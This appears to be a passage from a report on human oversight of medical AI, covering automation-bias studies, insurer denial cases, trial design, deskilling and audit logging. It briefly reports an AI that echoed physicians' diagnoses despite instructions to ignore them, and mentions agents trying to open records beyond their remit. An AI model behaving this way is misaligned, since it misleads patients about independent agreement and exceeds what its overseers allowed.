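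The two descriptions are compatible, since a doctor can do much better with an AI than alone and still do no better than the AI would by itself. Doing no better than the AI is also different from doing worse. If the radiologist's review left the number of wrong reports at 10 a day, supporters of a final-decision rule could still defend it on grounds of consent or accountability, and opponents would have to base their case on cost and delay.

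*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies that are closer to the X-ray tool. In each, radiologists or other doctors looked for cancer on scans with and without AI assistance. The review pooled results from 23 of the studies. With AI, sensitivity, the share of patients with cancer whom the doctors correctly identified, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Specificity, the share of patients without cancer whom they correctly cleared, rose from 0.82 to 0.87.

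Zhao and colleagues describe the overall improvement as not statistically significant, which probably understates the evidence for it. In most of these studies the same doctors read the same scans twice, so the natural test is how much each doctor changed. The published papers rarely gave those figures, so the review had to compare two separate averages, each with a wide margin of error. However, half of the 34 studies raised concerns about bias, mostly because doctors may remember a scan from the first reading.

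The gains were smaller for chest X-rays. In seven studies of lung cancer, AI raised sensitivity from 0.55 to 0.62 and specificity from 0.90 to 0.91. On average, about half the patients in the review's test sets had cancer, far more than any hospital sees. Suppose instead that 2 of the hospital's 200 daily scans show a cancer. Over 100 days, unaided doctors would find 110 of the 200 cancers and raise 1,980 false alarms. With the AI, they would find 124 and raise about 1,780, so 14 more patients would get an early diagnosis and about 200 would avoid an unnecessary CT scan.

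That would be a good reason to buy the tool if doctors who rarely see a cancer perform like those who see one in every second scan. It isn't a reason to require a doctor, because the review excluded studies that only compared AI with doctors, and its pooled figures don't include the AI alone. The AI alone might have found 100 of the 200 cancers, or 150.

### Reviewers who trust the AI too little

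Reviewers can give an AI's advice too much weight or too little. In the best-known experiment on chest X-rays, which involved 227 professional radiologists and 324 past X-rays, they mostly gave it too little. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which re-uses the data, describes one version of the experiment, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases and estimated the probability of disease. They read 15 cases with only the image, 15 with the image and the AI's estimate, 15 with the image and the patient's clinical history, and 15 with all three.

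Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, summarise a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a study he worked on. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Yet seeing its estimates didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, because they didn't adjust their own estimates enough towards the AI's. If a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of fluid around a lung, and an AI with a better record than hers puts it at 80%, her final estimate should usually be much closer to 80% than to 20%.

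Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the sources it cited, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, they changed 110 of their 736 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

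On the usual comparison this is a clear success, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. But the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. It made 92 errors, while the physicians making the final decision made 128. They corrected 31 of CORA's errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the cases where CORA was right, mainly because they kept their wrong initial answer.

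Like the X-ray readers, these physicians would have scored higher by deferring to the AI. But they were answering exam-style questions and could learn about the patient only from the text. A dermatologist in a clinic can also touch the rash and ask how long it has been there.

### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

The physicians in the same experiment also sometimes trusted CORA too much. When a physician had started with the right answer and CORA offered a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer. They kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one did. Physicians were therefore much more likely to accept an error that seemed to have a source behind it, which is a concern for any tool whose wrong reports look like its correct ones.

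*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports another trial, in which researchers deliberately added errors to the AI's advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with errors in three of the six. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

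No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none. The advice also contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Still, the results give a rough idea of how many errors the physicians caught. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases when all the advice was sound, and in 76.1% when half of it was flawed. If the planted errors explain the whole difference, the physicians were right in about 62% of the flawed cases. Even that figure overstates how well they caught errors, because according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, and the rest never saw the bad advice.

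The trial closest to the case of the man with the cough involved mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study published in July 2026, in which ten experienced readers looked for breast cancer in 60 cases, first unaided and then six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14.

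Readers typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked alone, but 39% when they could see that the AI had marked nothing. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. False alarms did not reduce their accuracy in the same way. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the AI had flagged, compared with 21% when they worked alone. The difference may arise because readers can inspect a marked area and dismiss it, but nothing draws their attention to a cancer that the AI has missed.

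This was a pilot study with ten readers and an unusually difficult set of images, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. If they applied to lung scans, a radiologist who looked at the man's scan without the tool would have a 71% chance of seeing the shadow, and one who had already seen the tool's clean report would have a 39% chance. To estimate *c*, a hospital therefore has to test its radiologists with the tool running, on scans the tool misreads, rather than test how well they read scans on their own.

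### An experiment in which review worked

The full results of the knee MRI experiment that Bauer cites are much more favourable to the clinicians than its figure for automation bias suggests. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when working with the AI.

The 40 clinicians read the same 200 scans with and without the AI, in random order and two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. Out of 8,000 readings, errors fell from about 1,020 to 290. The AI misled the clinicians on 132 scans they had got right by themselves and corrected them on 833 they had got wrong. So the 45.5% is a large share of the small number of errors made with the AI. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

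The AI alone was right on about 91% of the scans, so here the clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. The table compares this result with the dermatology one, using rates calculated from each study's published counts.

| | Knee MRI scans | Dermatology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 87.2% right | 70.8% right |
| AI alone | About 91% right | 87.5% right |
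| Clinicians with AI | 96.4% right | 82.6% right |
| AI errors the clinicians put right (*c*) | About 67% | 34% |
| Right AI answers the clinicians rejected (*w*) | About 0.7% | 10% |
| How many times larger *c* was than *w* | Roughly 100 | 3 |
| How many times larger it had to be | 10 | 7 |

In both experiments the AI was better than the average clinician, so going by the pooled studies, both groups should have done worse with the AI than it did alone. The 15 knee clinicians who didn't specialise in sports medicine were much less accurate than the AI. They were right on 79% of scans alone, but on 95.5% with the AI. Evidently, a reviewer who is worse than the AI overall can still improve on its results.

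Several things may explain the difference, and a hospital can control only some of them. The knee clinicians had the patient's history and examination results as well as the scan. They saw how confident the AI was in each diagnosis, and the researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes beforehand. The AI was also very accurate when it was confident, so its errors were concentrated in the cases where the clinicians had been told to be careful. But in a middle band of uncertain cases, they did worse with the AI than without it. The dermatologists started further behind their AI, and they had already committed to an answer when they saw its advice.

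The dermatology experiment ran CORA on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. When CORA ran on GPT-5, it was right 93% of the time on a larger set of similar questions. With that version, the physicians would have needed to be about 13 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, rather than 7 times.

### What happened in working hospitals and clinics

In every study so far in this section, the doctors were taking a test and knew that no patient depended on their answers. There is now some evidence from ordinary care, but it concerns different questions.

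In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in an American hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% of the time when it reported none. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged and others rejected almost none, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on who was on duty.

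The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, which would mean their review was improving, or they may equally have stopped checking. The hospital's statistics would look the same in either case, so finding out which happened would require an independent record of which patients really had clots.

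The researchers used later scans to check whether radiologists had been right to override the AI. Some patients whom a radiologist had diagnosed with a clot against the AI's advice had another scan within 30 days. In 54% of these later scans, the AI and the radiologist agreed that there was no clot. Some of the overrides were presumably mistakes, but the figure can't be read as an error rate because treatment may have dissolved some clots before the second scan.

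The hospital system performed 16% more of these scans than before, each radiologist read nearly twice as many a month, and patients were no more likely to die. This is reassuring about AI with a reviewer, but a radiologist read every scan throughout, so the results are not evidence about AI used without a reviewer.

The best trial in real patients is the Kenyan one that Ranji mentioned. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without an AI assistant. The trial reversed the usual roles, so the officer made the decisions and the AI checked the notes, raising a red alert if something appeared wrong or dangerous.

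Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the result leaned towards a small benefit from the AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. There was little room for a larger benefit because about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure.

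A panel of experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice to be at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Across all 1,000 cases, the officers followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's actions clinically unjustified in 716. The officers therefore seem to have wasted a lot of good advice. Still, nobody knows whether patients would have done better if the officers had followed every alert, because the trial had no group in which they had to.

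An earlier study in the same clinics supports Ranji's warning that scores can improve without patients getting healthier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), some of whose authors work for OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without an almost identical tool, and independent physicians looked for errors. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* reports that clinicians with the AI had a 16% lower risk of making a diagnostic error. That result alone would suggest that many patients benefited, but the later trial couldn't confirm this. Likewise, the errors that human reviewers introduce or remove may not change patients' health.

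### What would settle the question

The evidence lacks a trial in ordinary care that compares three groups: doctors deciding alone, the AI deciding alone, and doctors deciding after seeing the AI's output. Without the AI-only group, researchers can show that AI improves doctors' decisions, but not that adding a doctor improves on the AI alone.

Sample size isn't the main obstacle, at least for the X-ray tool. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 11,000 scans in each group to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 5.85%, or 10 wrong reports a day from 11.7. The hospital performs 11,000 scans in eight weeks. Proving an effect on deaths or hospital admissions is much harder. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would have required more than 100,000 patients.

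An ethics committee might well refuse to let the tool report on patients with nobody checking, though it would have less reason to refuse in a clinic that has no radiologist. Elsewhere, the hospital could record the tool's report before the radiologist sees the scan, then record her final report, and follow all the patients for a year, whether or not the two reports agreed. That would give the hospital *e*, *c* and *w* without withholding review from anyone. Like a silent trial, this method would work less well for decisions about treatment.

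Any such study should run for a long time, because the radiologists looking for blood clots changed their behaviour substantially between the first year and the second. A three-month trial would have captured only the early, more sceptical phase. Researchers would also have to repeat the measurements when the developer released a better model, since a reviewer who improves decisions made with the current version may make them worse with the next.

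Finally, the trial would have to count each type of error separately. The radiologist in the earlier example corrects 40% of wrong reports and overturns 3% of right ones. We can suppose that the tool's 10 daily errors are 4 missed findings and 6 false alarms. Most right reports are "normal", so we can also assume for now that all the errors he introduces are false alarms.

| | Missed findings a day | False alarms a day | All errors a day |
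|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Tool with his review | 2.4 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

His review produces more errors in total but fewer missed findings, which are the more dangerous kind. Patients benefit overall if a missed finding does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm, and almost everyone would say that a missed tumour is that much worse than an unnecessary CT scan. On these numbers, the doctors' organisations would be right to want the reviewer there, even though Emanuel would be right that he makes the tool less accurate.

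A small change would reverse this. Suppose that 2 of the 5.7 correct reports he overturns each day were true warnings, which he deleted because the shadow looked harmless to him. Patients would then have 4.4 missed findings and 7.3 false alarms a day, which is still 11.7 errors in total but more of each kind than if he had signed nothing.

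## Can review be organised so that people catch the machine's errors?

A reviewer who deletes correct warnings can leave patients worse off than the tool would alone. If a reviewer signs off on the tool's output without checking it, the review makes no difference to patients, but the records will show that a qualified person made the decision. The best-documented allegations of this practice come from American health insurance.

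### Signing without reading

In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. The software, which is simple by current standards, flags a claim if the patient's test isn't on Cigna's list of accepted tests for the diagnosis. A company doctor then signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

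At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 50 doctors over the two months. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. PxDx made those claims cheap to deny because doctors no longer had to open the file.

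One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had correctly shown a patient to be short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a denial, so most mistakes would never come to light. The company called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

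Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed. Cigna had argued that it met its health plans' requirement for a medical director to decide because its doctors used the algorithm. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge's distinction between deciding and signing is useful, but it depends on the wording of particular health plans, and the ruling addressed only whether the claim was plausible.

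In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides in the case proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to apply to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

The other prominent case concerns UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict. The tool predicts how many days of rehabilitation or nursing care a patient will need after an illness or injury by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. Families who sued in 2023 say that UnitedHealth let these predictions replace doctors' judgement and that it cut off care too soon. The company's Optum division replies that the tool only supports care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

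NaviHealth allegedly pressured staff to agree with the machine. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the company set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also corrects a popular claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. According to the lawsuit, about 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than most.

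The surviving claims are for breach of contract. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* explains that they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept promises in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, including performance reviews and pay data for the staff involved. These could show whether employees were penalised for disagreeing with the tool.

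In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the families also argue that members overpaid for their insurance, because their premiums partly paid for a human review they didn't get. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company add that defence on 1 September (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

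Neither court has ruled on whether doctors really made the decisions. Patients often can't prove that software handled their claims. Insurers have denied that it did in several cases, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that proving otherwise can be difficult. The judge in the Cigna case dismissed three plaintiffs because the company said PxDx had not processed their claims.

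### What a reviewer needs

The insurance cases suggest most of the conditions for a real review. The reviewer needs enough time, the relevant information, the competence to judge it, the authority to change the result, and no penalty for using that authority. Cigna's doctors allegedly lacked the time and information, and naviHealth's staff allegedly faced penalties for changing the result.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) derive similar conditions from research on people working with automated systems. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a hospital could not meet their standard just by producing signed approvals.

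If the radiologist who checks the chest X-ray tool has 200 scans to review in an eight-hour day, she has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, with no breaks. She needs the patient's earlier scans, the reason for the referral, and the authority to change a report without a manager's approval. If the hospital ranked its radiologists by how often they agreed with the tool, it would repeat naviHealth's alleged mistake. A target for overrides would be no better, because she could meet it by overturning correct reports. The hospital can instead check a sample of her decisions, both agreements and overrides, against what later happened to the patients.

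Reviewers can miss the machine's errors even under good conditions. The mammography readers in the pilot study were experienced and faced no penalty for disagreeing with the AI, but when they could see that it had marked nothing, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. Researchers have therefore tried changing what reviewers see and when they see it.

### Accuracy warnings and traffic lights

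A reviewer who knows which outputs are doubtful can spend more time on them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases.

Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give them a realistic idea of how far to trust it. With each case, they saw a score for the advice and a red, amber or green light. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

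The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. That gain is about half the 14 points by which planted errors lowered physicians' scores in the earlier trial in Pakistan, but the comparison is loose because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The physicians got both cues, so we can't tell from the headline result which one helped. The warnings were also unusually useful because half the advice was wrong. In a hospital where 95% of outputs are right, people would soon learn to ignore a light that turned red too often.

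The traffic light is a second machine review. It works when the other models make different mistakes from the first, as they often did in the Doctorina comparison. If all the models miss the same faint shadow, the man with the cough gets a wrong report marked green, and the radiologist has even less reason to look closely.

### Who judges first

Another approach is to protect the reviewer's independence by having her commit to an answer before she sees the machine's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order matters by randomly assigning 70 American physicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In both groups, it could also produce a summary of where it and the physician agreed and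 disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources, such as search engines and medical databases | 75% | – |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 9.9 points |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 6.8 points |
| AI alone | 87% | Not reported |

The two orders differed by 3 points, which could easily be chance. The trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points, so either order could still have a modest advantage. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. This is some evidence against the common advice that doctors should always decide before seeing the AI's opinion.

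The 75% baseline is the second-opinion group's own score before it saw the AI. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the 6.8-point gain may come from taking a second look at the case. After the group saw the AI, its scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

The AI was also influenced by the physicians. Everett and colleagues found that the AI's own list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of a sample of cases where the AI went first, but in 48% where it had already been given the physician's answer, even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. A patient may therefore think a doctor and an AI agreed independently when the AI was repeating the doctor's opinion. A hospital can avoid this by running the AI on the case before anyone enters a diagnosis, then hiding its answer until the physician has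 finished.

An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant improvement when physicians used ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the difference. They may be right, but experience could explain some of it, because about a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs.

Seeing the AI's answer first did no harm here, whereas a clean AI result misled the mammogram readers. A likely reason for the difference is that this AI offered five possible diagnoses, which gave physicians more to think about, while an unmarked mammogram suggests there is nothing left to find. The physicians also spent more than ten minutes on each case. The X-ray tool's "normal" is more like the unmarked mammogram, and the radiologist has less than three minutes, so she probably still has good reason to look at the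 image first.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

If a tool explains its answer, a reviewer can in principle check the reasoning and find any mistake. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of GPT-4 output on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI.

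Radiologists who saw an AI diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group, which had no AI. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation gained 5 points, and those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gained 2.5. Neither of these smaller gains was clearly different from zero. After the researchers adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the group with the list did 4.8 points worse than the control group.

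The result for the list is surprising, since doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. But the advice also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, in 15 when it gave a plain answer, and in 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first diagnosis. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may therefore come from better answers rather than better checking.

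An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as CORA's citations did in the dermatology experiment. A hospital should therefore test explanations on cases where the tool is wrong and count how often reviewers notice the error. Asking radiologists whether they find the explanations helpful would not show this. In Everett and colleagues' trial, nearly all the physicians said the AI had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, including many whose scores had not improved with it.

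Explanations also help less when the X-ray tool reports a normal chest, because the tool has no shadow to outline. "No suspicious areas found" only repeats the answer, so the radiologist has to search the whole image to check it.

### Dividing the cases

A hospital could also have people review only some cases. At the transplant symposium that Ramesh and colleagues summarise, Pranav Rajpurkar proposed a "gating" model in which the AI would handle the cases it was confident about and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. In the chest X-ray experiment, AI advice reduced errors by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, but uncertain AI advice made radiologists perform worse.

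The earlier arithmetic shows why this might work. Suppose the X-ray tool is unsure about 40 of the day's 200 scans, 8 of its 10 errors are among them, and the reviewer is the radiologist who corrects 40% of wrong reports and overturns 3% of right ones.

| | Scans | Wrong reports without review | Wrong reports with his review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool unsure | 40 | 8 | 5.8 |
| Tool confident | 160 | 2 | 5.9 |
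| All scans | 200 | 10 | 11.7 |

If the radiologist reviews every scan, patients get 11.7 wrong reports. If he reviews only the 40 doubtful scans, they get about 7.8, and he reads a fifth as many images. His habits are the same in both cases, but on the doubtful scans the tool is wrong often enough for his corrections to outnumber his mistakes.

The two parts of the proposal are hard to combine. Advice helped most when the AI was confident, but under gating the radiologist never sees those cases, only the ones where the AI's advice is least reliable. A hospital would probably need two thresholds, a very high one for letting the tool report alone and a lower one for showing its advice to a radiologist who asks.

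Like any arrangement that relies on the tool to flag its own difficulties, gating could also fail if drift made the tool miss more shadows without making it less confident. The hospital would still need to re-read a random sample of the confident reports. If a rule required a person to decide every case, the hospital could not use gating.

### Sweden's trial in breast screening

In the best large test of dividing cases by risk, Sweden's MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every scan. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard method or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software rated each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9 and two read those rated 10, with the software helping them find suspicious areas.

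Ramesh and colleagues report that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work and no increase in false alarms. Those figures don't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. Some of these were visible on the earlier scan, and others grew later.

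| | Two radiologists, no AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be chance. The trial was designed to check that AI didn't make screening substantially worse, and it met that standard. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer two years earlier can still matter a great deal, though the trial hasn't shown that using AI reduces deaths.

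This trial is much stronger evidence than any of the experiments with written cases, because the researchers followed real patients. It took place in one Swedish region with one AI system, so other countries may not get the same results.

The trial also gives little support to either side on whether a person must always decide. A radiologist read every scan, so the results don't show that AI can clear women alone. But the programme got better results with far fewer human readings, which counts against the view that more human review is always safer. The saving came from dropping the second reader for most women. A hospital where only one radiologist reads each chest X-ray would have to go from one reader to none to make a similar saving, and the trial didn't test that.

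### Losing the skill to review

All these arrangements assume that the reviewer can still do the task well without the machine. A Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, gives a reason to doubt this. Four centres began using AI in late 2021 to help find polyps during colonoscopies. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

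The researchers counted the patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If the fall was due to lost skill, the doctors missed adenomas in about 6 more patients in every 100 than they would have before.

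The study wasn't a randomised test of deskilling, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. With the AI's help they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%. Since AI usually increases detection, this suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed as well. Three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have fallen into the habit of waiting for the AI to point things out, which could be easier to reverse.

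*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a newer experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Developers who had asked the AI to explain things, rather than simply do them, tended to score better. Programming differs from medicine, and a quiz taken straight after one task is weak evidence about effects over a career, but random assignment avoids the main weakness of the Polish study.

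Skill loss is a particular problem for a final-decision rule because the rule can help cause it. A hospital that must keep a reviewer but wants to save time will tend to have her glance at the tool's report instead of reading the scan herself. After some years she may be less able to spot the tool's errors, though she still signs off on each decision. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

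If the radiologist who corrected 6 of the tool's 10 daily errors lost a fifth of that ability, about the same relative fall as in Poland, she would correct 4.8. If she still overturned 2 correct reports, patients would get 7.2 wrong reports a day instead of 6. Her review would still be worthwhile, because without it they would get 10. But the hospital wouldn't see the decline in its sign-off records, and if it had to switch the tool off, it would be relying on a less skilled radiologist.

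The hospital could have her read 20 scans a day without the tool and show her its reports only afterwards. If she already reviews every scan, this adds little work, and her disagreements with the tool would show how well she is reading and whether the tool is drifting. Nobody yet knows whether 20 is enough to maintain the skill. Trainees would need far more because they are still building it. Gating could make that harder, since the tool would take most of the routine scans from which new radiologists learn what a normal chest looks like.

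## What an audit trail must record, and whether it exposes failures

To tell whether its radiologist is catching fewer of the tool's errors, a hospital would have to know what the tool reported, what she did with each report, and what turned out to be wrong with the patient. A list of signatures doesn't include that information.

### The entry for one X-ray

Suppose the man with the cough had his scan on 14 May, and another doctor found the tumour the following January. A full entry for the scan might look like this.

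| Field | The man's entry | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 10:42:07 | The order of events |
| Patient reference | A code, not his name | Which later scans and diagnoses belong to him |
| Input | A link to the image, and the make of X-ray machine | Whether the tool read the right image, and whether errors cluster on one machine |
| Model and software version | 4.2 | Whether an update caused the error, and which other patients it affected |
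| Settings | Report a shadow only if its probability is above 30% | Whether someone set the threshold too high |
| Output and confidence | "Normal"; probability of a shadow 22% | How close the tool came to raising a warning |
| Who saw it, and for how long | Radiologist 7, 11 seconds | Whether anyone had a real chance to catch the error |
| Decision and reason | Accepted, no reason given | Whether a person removed a warning or never saw one |
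| Later outcome | Tumour found in January | Whether the report was wrong at all |

The logged settings and confidence figure show that the tool detected something and that the threshold suppressed the warning. The hospital might therefore lower the threshold, which would cause more false alarms, instead of waiting for a better model. If the log had contained only the word "normal", investigators would have concluded that the tool failed to detect the shadow.

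Recording the software version matters most when a fault affects many patients. *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World* (Bailo, Nittari and colleagues, 2026) lists untracked model updates among the ways that governance of medical AI fails in practice. If version 4.2 turns out to be faulty, a hospital that recorded the version used for each scan can re-read only the scans that 4.2 handled, instead of re-reading every scan or guessing which were affected.

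The outcome is the hardest field to fill because it arrives months later, often at another hospital. Staff should add it as a new entry that refers to the earlier one, so that nobody has a reason to edit the earlier one.

A log can also keep any explanation the tool displayed, such as an outline around a suspicious area. The saved explanation shows what the radiologist saw, but it is weak evidence of how the tool reached its answer. Bailo and colleagues note that different explanation methods can produce conflicting explanations of the same case.

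Nobody can draw up a complete list of fields in advance. CEN-CENELEC's draft international standard on AI logging, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, acknowledges that developers often can't know what to record until a system is running. For example, the make of the X-ray machine would have seemed trivial before the hospital bought a new one in March.

### What an agent's log adds

Suppose the hospital also uses an AI agent to arrange follow-up scans. For one patient, the agent looks up earlier images, asks a doctor to approve a CT scan, and hands the booking to a second agent. Its log needs to record each tool call, with the instruction sent and the reply received, and each delegation, with the request made and the permissions passed on. For an approval, the log should show who gave it and what was on their screen at the time, since a doctor who saw only "CT scan recommended" had less information to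 base the decision on than one who saw the image.

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) describe a log of this kind for banks' security teams in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*. It records prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, findings and approvals, as well as every action the system refused to let an agent take. These refusals can reveal an agent that repeatedly tries to open records outside its remit, so someone can fix the problem before it causes harm. The design is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it works in production.

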